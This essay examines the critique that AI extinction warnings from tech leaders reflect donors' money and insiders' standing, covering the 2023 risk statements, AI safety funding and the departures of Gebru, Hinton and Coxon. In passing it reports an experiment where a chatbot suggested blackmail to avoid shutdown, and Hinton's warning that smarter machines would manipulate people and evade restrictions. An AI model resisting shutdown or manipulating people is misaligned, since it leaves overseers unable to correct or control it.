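# Who Sets the Agenda on AI Risk: The Critique of Tech Leaders' Warnings and the Replies to It

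## The warnings, the objection and the people on each side

Since 2023, founders of AI companies and eminent academics have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control. Writers on the subject usually call this danger "existential risk". Many of the warnings are risk statements, meaning open letters or short declarations about AI danger that people sign publicly. Critics reply that the signatories get attention through their money, status and connections. They add that the warnings draw attention away from present harms, meaning the biased decisions, poor conditions for data workers, lost jobs and surveillance that AI systems and their development already cause. Researchers had argued over these priorities for some years, but two risk statements in the spring of 2023 made the argument far more public.

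### The two statements of 2023

The first warning came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, its open letter of 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model, then only weeks old. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The signatories also asked for new regulatory authorities, watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

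Their reasons were more mixed than the later quarrel suggests. Two of the four questions they put to readers were about machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs. The other two were about nonhuman minds that might replace people and losing control of civilisation.

On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories and led its story with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total reached 27,565 by 5 May and passed 30,000 by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). The earliest figures are slightly unreliable because the letter spread on social media before its release date and unknown people added false names. Many company heads and founders signed, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Evan Sharp of Pinterest, but professors make up more than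 half of the prominent signatories the institute chose to display. They include Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the most prestigious prize in computing), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Few people at the leading AI laboratories signed.

That changed with the second statement, a single sentence of 22 words published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit. The *Statement on AI Risk* declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories asked for no pause and no particular law. Fortune (2023) remarked on the lack of specific goals, which was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*,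 that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". He wanted a text that people could sign while disagreeing about the remedy. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, had stayed off the March letter because he thought China would carry on if America stopped, but he signed the May statement.

More than 350 people had signed at release, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the firms building the most advanced systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also drew attention to three Turing Award winners, several textbook authors, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No one in Meta's leadership signed. Roose reported that the organisers first showed the sentence to a few famous experts. It reached the laboratories through them, and employees there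 added their names. Of the first fifty people on the Center's list, 21 held posts at technology companies. The Center chose the order of the list, so this count is better evidence of whom it wanted readers to notice than of who signed overall.

### The first organised objection

The March letter opened by asserting that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote to that sentence cited twelve pieces of research. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four of the researchers behind those works had objected in public within days. Margaret Mitchell, who had previously overseen ethical AI research at Google, said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. She also thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms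 right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Her co-authors Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised the letter on Twitter.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut accepted that AI could bear on existential threats, but rejected the idea that the danger would arise only with a much more capable machine. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". She also thought that other important risks lacked "Hollywood-level attention".

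Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation meant only that the cited authors endorsed that one sentence. This does not quite answer the complaint, because the critics disputed that same sentence, with its premise of human-competitive AI. Bender's paper with Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), dealt with harms from large language models. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* pointed out that none of these harms centred on AI becoming too powerful.

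The four authors of that paper set out their case together on 31 March. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, listed three kinds of ongoing harm that they said the letter did not address:

- exploitation of workers and mass taking of data for products that profit a few firms;
- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the supply of information;
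- concentration of power in few hands.

They blamed the omission on longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future deserve the same moral weight as people alive now. They also argued that the phrase "powerful digital minds" inflates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They were judging the capabilities of early 2023 systems, which were far weaker than those of 2026. Their point about responsibility does not depend on how capable the systems are, since a company can be as answerable for a strong system as for a weak one.

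Gebru and colleagues are right that the letter contains nothing about data workers or the taking of data, but their charge goes too far on synthetic media. The signatories had asked about propaganda and called for watermarking, a proposal the critics welcomed. Both sides also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the decisions. The critics added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money should not make them either, and that immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists and gig workers should have a say. The critics also wanted firms to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate.

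The Future of Life Institute responded on the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described discrimination, misinformation, harm to labour and concentrated economic power as deeply concerning, and said that work on present and future dangers was not "mutually exclusive". The Center for AI Safety's May press release likewise called it crucial to address the harms people already feel. These assurances did little to settle the dispute. Bender responded to the May statement by saying that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias (quoted in Goudarzi, 2023).

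The dispute continues in late 2026. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development. Two days later, Lennard (2026) restated the 2023 objection against them in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Gebru did the same in October in a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

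### Two communities, and many people in neither

Accounts of the dispute usually sort people into two groups. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and advocates concerned mainly with severe risks from advanced AI. Many of its members have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with present harms and with who holds power over AI. Its members tend to come from research on algorithmic bias and from the social study of science and technology.

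The labels are useful as long as nobody assumes that everyone fits one of them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the two stereotypes and then challenge them, but they do find real differences. The deepest may be about a factual question. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is negligibly likely, or impossible, in the foreseeable future. This leads to other disagreements, including over how urgent the matter is, where money should go, and whether the other side seems to be arguing in good faith. The two groups also differ in values. Safety work leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

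Yet Bristow and colleagues list at least as many things that the two groups share, such as doubts about how seriously companies take these matters and support for many of the same policies. They also list questions that don't divide people neatly into two camps: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous. A person can combine answers to these in ways that fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues rely on description and argument rather than a survey, so their work doesn't show how many people hold each combination of views.

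The lists of signatories offer some support. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, and Marc Rotenberg, who led the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the March letter. Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, signed the May statement. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips criticised fellow writers on the left for dismissing the alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that benefits the industry by exaggerating AI's power. Phillips accepts that the hype exists but considers the dangers real, and wants organised labour and state regulation to confront them.

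### The critique as five claims

Two ideas from social science help state the objection precisely. Social capital is the advantage a person draws from connections, reputation and membership of respected institutions. For example, if two parents send a school equally good letters about a broken gate, the one who used to sit on its board and still has the head teacher's phone number might get an answer sooner. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems people discuss, rather than what they conclude. The secretary of a residents' association who puts parking first on a meeting's agenda and the leaking roof last changes what the neighbours discuss without changing their opinions on either.

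Both ideas fit the events of 2023. The Future of Life Institute listed signatories' medals and fellowships beside their names. The Center for AI Safety said its one-sentence statement was partly meant to "open up discussion". The Future of Life Institute later said its letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", citing hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But these came in the months after ChatGPT's release and might have happened without the letter.

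With these terms the critique comes apart into five claims.

1. **Money builds a field around one kind of risk.** Rich donors pay for institutes, research posts and campaigns, and the subject acquires experts. In 2023 critics pointed to the Musk Foundation, a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, which answers a narrower charge.
2. **Standing decides whose warning the press and public hear.** On this view a warning travels because of who signs it, and people with equally good evidence but less social capital go unheard.
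3. **Money and standing together give access to rule-making.** In the month of the May statement, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden to talk about regulation. A meeting is evidence of access; whether it altered any rule is another matter.
4. **Present harms lose attention as a result.** This is the distraction hypothesis, and it covers money and regulation as well as attention. Bristow and colleagues note that people in the AI safety community dispute the imbalance of resources, and that the two sides disagree about how far a gain for one concern is a loss for the other.
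5. **The speakers benefit.** Talk of immense power can attract investors and recruits, and burdensome rules may hurt small rivals more than large firms. Critics often call the second effect regulatory capture, a situation in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. Donors might have built a large field whose members never had access to legislators. Companies might profit from extinction warnings even if those warnings drew no attention away from present harms. That profit would not require bad faith. Bristow and colleagues observe that well-meaning academics can serve corporate interests without intending to. The fourth claim matters most morally, because without it the critics have described an unequal conversation but not a harmful diversion. Even if all five were true, they would not settle whether advanced AI could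 cause human extinction, because companies can profit from warnings that are true.

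## How money builds a research field around one kind of risk

The idea that machines might escape human control predates the donors who fund research on it. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. A commenter on the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* points out that *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea through popular culture. If money made a difference, it was by turning an old worry into an occupation with salaries, training and something like journals.

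*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces how donors funded the field. One of its first organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI and turned to the dangers in 2005. It relied on a few private donors. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute. From 2016 a much larger donor, Open Philanthropy, became the main funder, spending mostly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and independent researchers, kept the older institutes going and helped to start new ones. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

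### From a grant to a career

The steps are easiest to follow in one training programme. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to some Stanford students who thought a summer course could prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Now known as MATS, it takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and admits 4 to 7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, presents the programme as a success and discloses that his wife works there.

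A critic could cite the same facts as proof that a donor's early choice shaped what a cohort of able programmers learned to worry about. But the 80% figure doesn't show how much difference the donor made, because people who apply to MATS are usually interested in the subject already, and some would have entered the field without the program.

Grantmakers in this field argue about the same problem among themselves. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff report that some people in the AI safety community think the grant helped speed up a dangerous technology, while others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere a little later and that the grant bought some influence over safety. No one can check what would have happened without the grant.

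What happens after training is better documented. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the connections around METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired former staff of Coefficient, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the careers service 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources thought people generally handle such ties in good faith. The ties still create the appearance of a conflict of interest. Transformer has a similar tie, since Coefficient is its main funder.

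### Where the community makes its knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tried to describe the whole arrangement in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). A group's epistemic culture is its habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the work as an ethnography, a close description of a group based on its own activities.

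The team began its research in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was putting large sums into the field. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the researchers wanted to see what new money would do for a community that was already tight-knit and well placed. They started with grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and looked at who did the funded work. Their analysis covers forecasting, research, prize competitions, and community-building through careers advice and web forums.

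80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, belongs to the first of these. Fenwick and Qureshi write in an article for the organisation that it has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It compares causes by their importance, how much extra work would help and how few people already work on them. A student who accepts the ranking can look for work on the organisation's own job board. Ahmed said on Overthink's *Episode 101* that the board listed jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government.

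Forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is, and lawmakers and journalists can then quote the date or percentage. Donors still pay for this work. In 2026 a group of them granted $275,000 to the forecasting site Manifold, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Critics object that such numbers look firmer than they are. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp point out that a probability of human-level AI by some year is a collection of personal judgements, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin tosses. But personal judgements can have a track record. Berger, who came to AI risk as a sceptic, wrote in March 2026 that people who expected rapid progress had predicted it much more accurately than he had. Their record is good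 evidence about the pace of AI but much weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody can score extinction forecasts in advance.

Ahmed gives the example of the "course buyout", in which the FTX Future Fund paid universities to release some computer science professors from a semester of teaching so that they could study AI safety. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of these professors thought of the money as a grant from somewhere and did not look into the donor's aims. A donor can change what professors study even if they do not share the donor's philosophy. Other researchers in the community post papers on web forums without formal peer review, and colleagues build on them within days.

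The FTX Future Fund also provides the clearest example of a prize. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. The fund was inviting disagreement, which counts against the idea that donors pay only for agreement. But it also chose the questions that people who disagreed would spend their time on, which is agenda-setting in the strict sense. Within months, FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead told entrants that the prizes would very probably never be paid. He suggested they save their work for a similar contest that Open Philanthropy planned for 2023.

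Ahmed and colleagues describe these habits well, but they deliberately studied one community and left out AI ethics, so their work cannot show that AI safety owes more to donors than other fields do. Campos and Schiff describe an AI ethics field with its own conferences, nonprofits and newly created jobs, which also need funding. The study's review was unusual too. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers, several of which had struggled to find a publisher. Her co-editor thought mainstream reviewers had been discouraging criticism of their own community. He may be right, but critics who review one another's work also overlook weaknesses in the views they share, as believers on a forum do.

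The community also disagrees more than its shared institutions might suggest. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 how AI might cause a catastrophe and what would prevent one. Many held the standard view that misaligned AI is the main threat, but the group was more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect.

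### What the money adds up to

Writers on both sides cite funding totals that measure different things. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects early estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruist sources in 2019. Later figures are far larger and vary depending on what they include.

| Amount | Period | What the figure covers | Source |
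|---|---|---|---|
| $330 million | 2016 to 2023 | Open Philanthropy's grants to the field, added up over the years | Campos and Schiff |
| $157 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research only; the 2024 figure was $46 million | Coefficient Giving |
| $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | Manifund |
| $409 million | 2025 | Public grants from two Coefficient funds, one of them for catastrophic risks in general | Manifund |
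| About $566 million | 2025 | Sum of the yearly totals for the funders on Manifund's list, with some money counted twice | Manifund |
| About $1.85 billion | 2026, expected | The same kind of sum, including $1 billion that Coefficient is allocating to all catastrophic risks | Manifund |

The two largest totals are rough. Manifund, which itself makes grants in the field, calls many of its numbers best guesses, and Coefficient's public database leaves out some very large awards, including one of $160 million. The 2026 total also includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said it was completing in June.

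Even rough figures show that funding is concentrated. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total. Moskovitz, its main funder, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, supplied the rest, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking scheme. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls it striking that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had all been in the field for a long time. AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. That could change quickly. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential new philanthropic spending, of which AI safety would get some fraction.

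Müller and Spielkamp argue that long-term AI risk already receives "outsized resources". They say they take such risks seriously but object to how donors choose what to fund. If a donor multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, they argue, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. They add that the resulting priorities suit Silicon Valley, because research on a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten anyone's current business.

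Their main figure is weaker than their reasoning. They say Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to alignment research, but that is a running total from the 2023 funding overview and was out of date by 2025. They also give no figure for work on present harms, which they need to support the word "outsized". Coefficient, the largest donor, doesn't apply the multiplication fully. It spends heavily on malaria and farm animals, and in 2026 it raised its commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends to $1 billion, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

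Money for work on present harms is harder to add up. The largest recent pledge came in October 2025, when ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Granted AI's *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research* describes a foundation-backed pooled fund with the same purposes, which starts making grants in 2026 for democracy, education, labour, culture and national security. The Humanity AI pledge averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient's two funds gave in 2025, and only part of it will go to work on the harms that critics of extinction warnings have in mind. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $75.8 million in 2025, but to groups that use AI for purposes such as health and disaster response, rather than to investigating what AI does to people. DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru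 founded in 2021, opened with only $3.7 million from several foundations.

The two pools of funding overlap a little. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient's call for proposals for $10 million to $30 million of work on AI and wellbeing, with particular attention to poorer countries. The examples in Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) include help for emerging economies whose labour markets AI disrupts. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 from the foundation, a member of the Humanity AI group, for international talks among scientists on AI safety. These exceptions are small, and on the available figures the critics are right that private donors give much more to severe future risks than to present harms. However, the totals omit university salaries and public research grants, which also pay for work on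 bias and labour.

Donors have two replies. The first is that hardly anyone else would fund the work. Berger recalls that very few philanthropists took rapid AI progress seriously when his organisation began, and Transformer notes that American federal agencies still have little interest in alignment research. This explains well how the imbalance arose, but it is a weaker defence of the imbalance today. Ahmed told Overthink that the old claim of neglect has "flipped".

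The other reply is that the sums are tiny compared with the industry's own spending. Transformer estimates the cost of computing for a single frontier model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, so one or a few training runs can cost as much as all the philanthropy in the table for that year. Berger says that people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. These comparisons are relevant to who controls the technology, but they do less to answer the critics' point, which is about how the much smaller budget for studying AI's dangers is divided.

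### Dependence on a few donors

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, published *Democratising Risk*, a paper that criticised existential-risk research for lacking a rigorous and safe method. According to Cremer, more than twenty people reviewed the paper before it was published as version 28. Some of them helped generously, but others accused the pair of poor scholarship or bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending donors. She said senior scholars told them privately that anyone who criticised central figures in effective altruism might lose access to the movement's money, including Open Philanthropy's, and that the pair lost collaborators and mentors over the paper.

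Cremer said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, so her account is evidence that researchers were afraid, not that any donor punished anyone. But scholars who expect a donor to resent criticism may drop it even if the donor does nothing. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied publicly in the same discussion that he was sorry and would be glad to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. The offer was decent, but critics who accepted it would again be applying to someone inside the movement.

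Transformer raises a related worry, though it is sympathetic to AI safety researchers. They left academia for understandable reasons: many professors thought the subject was fringe, peer review took months, and universities could not afford the computers. They built what Transformer calls a "parallel universe" with its own training, funding and publishing. To join the Alignment Forum, one of its main venues, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided ordinary publication, one common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

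Such closeness saves time, but it can also let a few people's tastes decide what everyone studies. Transformer's example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement of 2023, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the leadership of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, described the same pull in 2024: students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

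Other evidence suggests that money influences research less directly. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 323 documented events in the field from 2005 to June 2026 and finds that funding and research "stay out of step". If grants directly determined research topics, the two would probably move together, perhaps with a delay. However, a hand-built list of events cannot rule out that funding influences research more slowly, through training and hiring.

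The source of a researcher's salary does not make a claim false. Most medical research also depends on people who wanted a disease cured. But funding does affect how much weight to give to agreement among researchers. A thousand researchers reaching the same conclusion independently is strong evidence, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they read the same books, trained on the same programmes and rely on the same donor. Outsiders need to know who paid for the research so they can tell when to look harder at the arguments and experiments. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down links with effective altruism, the opposite of the disclosure that people expect from industry-funded science. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes written rules on documentation and the sharing of research materials, so that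 outsiders could check the community's claims without trusting its members.

### Paying for an audience

For about a decade, donors aimed their money mostly at elite institutions, but in 2026 some of it is going to people who make videos. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme launched in 2025, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The sum is small compared with those in the table above, but funding a creator differs from funding a fellowship because the creator brings an existing audience.

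ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has reached far more people through videos it paid for than through its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The money put the subject in front of people who had not gone looking for it, though view counts do not show whether anyone changed their mind.

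Some of the money funds content on subjects other than extinction. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include the automation of work. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, posts mainly about jobs. But the incentives of online video can favour more frightening claims. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley gathering about a video on an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, after which it reached 10 million views.

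In the Inquirer's article, a Washington Post report, Merve Hickok said that money pouring into the opposing AI camps had polarised the field and that civil rights needed more attention. Hickok is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, took sponsorship from ControlAI, which paid for his audience to hear about the danger but did not need him to agree. He said he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions, though he leaned towards the view that "it’s silly to think AI would kill us".

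## Why the same kind of warning is heard from some people and not from others

ControlAI paid for most of the views its warning received. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic for four months, gave much the same warning in seven posts on X, and the posts had 169 million views within five days. Critics of extinction warnings have said since 2023 that attention depends more on who is speaking than on the evidence. Coxon is a difficult case for them because he had a job at a leading company but wasn't famous. Two earlier departures from Google, Timnit Gebru's in 2020 and Geoffrey Hinton's in 2023, help to separate the possible reasons why some warnings get more attention than others.

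### Three departures

Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team when she co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models. It warned, among other things, that their training text contains a disproportionate share of racist and sexist views. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had sent the paper to many of the researchers it cited, including people who built such models and people likely to disagree. A Google vice-president still told her to retract it. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Gebru offered to take her name off if Google revealed who had criticised the paper and made its reviews more transparent, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. Google cut off her account soon afterwards. She says the company fired her, while the company says she resigned.

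By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition describing Gebru's dismissal as research censorship. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised in a memo to staff that Gebru, speaking to VentureBeat, called "dehumanizing". TIME later profiled her as one of the world's leading researchers on the limits of AI, and she appeared on the national interview programme Amanpour & Co. (PBS SoCal, *Fmr. Google Insider on Whistleblowers, Unions and AI Bias*). People did hear her, but the petition and the memo were about how Google had treated her. As a result, Google changed how it handles research disputes and departures, but the industry went on to release larger language models.

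Hinton was 75 and had spent a decade at Google when The New York Times put his departure on its front page on 2 May 2023. The same day, he told CNN (2023) that machines much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them and would find ways around any restrictions. He told 60 Minutes that he could not see "a path that guarantees safety", a remark Fortune (2024) repeated when he won the Nobel Prize. A week after the CNN interview he was on Gebru's old programme, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). By 4 May both the White House and Elon Musk had asked for his advice, according to Royle's *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (2023).

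Many people believed Hinton quit his job to warn the world, a story he has since called a myth. In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, he says he left because he could no longer program effectively, though leaving did let him talk about the risks more freely. He had no quarrel with Google and tweeted that it had "acted very responsibly". A columnist for IET, the British engineering institution, wrote that his departure was "not a Timnit Gebru/Margaret Mitchell re-run".

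Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he posted on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely thought their work might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably smaller, since X counts views and one person can account for several. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives a total of 169 million views.

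Other insiders immediately backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The singer Sheryl Crow also urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*).

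Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the posts with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support one bill. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of the largest AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

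Coxon may have had help with publicity. The publication Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, claimed that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had booked his interviews, although he had said he was not working with outside organisations. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the allegation in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. If true, it would explain the television appearances better than it would explain the spread of the posts.

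### What Hinton said about Gebru

In the CNN interview, Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Tapper called Gebru's concerns "his concerns", and Hinton pointed out that Gebru is a woman. Hinton said that the whistleblowers' concerns were rather different from his own and "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also thought it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

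Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, answered Hinton that week in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised Google employees against a contract for military drone software, and she says Google forced her out in 2019, which the company denies. She called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had shown no solidarity when younger colleagues took real risks. She heard his remark as a man with millions of dollars saying that the harms "aren't existential to me". In her experience, the earliest and most specific concerns had come mostly from women, particularly Black women, and had been easy for people to ignore. She summed up the response to Hinton as "Well, finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". She granted that leaving before speaking out was easier,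 but thought that employees who stay and collectively refuse work have more power.

Gebru told Rolling Stone India that Hinton was nowhere to be seen when Google dismissed her, and that she had been "yelling about this for a long time". Margaret Mitchell, her former co-lead, told Fortune (2023) that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out during a decade in a position of power.

Hinton replied that he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he had not commented publicly on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He stood by his ranking of the dangers, but added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

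The ranking is defensible if a takeover has a real chance of happening, because extinction would also kill everyone whom biased systems harm now. But the ranking does not address Whittaker's other point. When a company punishes one researcher for raising a concern and senior colleagues say nothing, the next researcher has more reason to keep quiet, whatever the concern is. People who fear extinction should be as worried about this as anyone. Hinton now says that employees cannot take a company's money without being influenced by its interests.

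### Fame, employer, message and timing

Coxon's case shows that a warning can reach a wide audience without a famous name behind it. Employment at a leading company may matter more, but we can't tell from these three cases, because all three people had worked at one. Videos on ControlAI's own channel offer a rough comparison from outside the companies, since they covered the same subject and hardly anyone watched them. Editors treated Coxon's employer as important. According to Fortune's headline, he quit in alarm at what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested.

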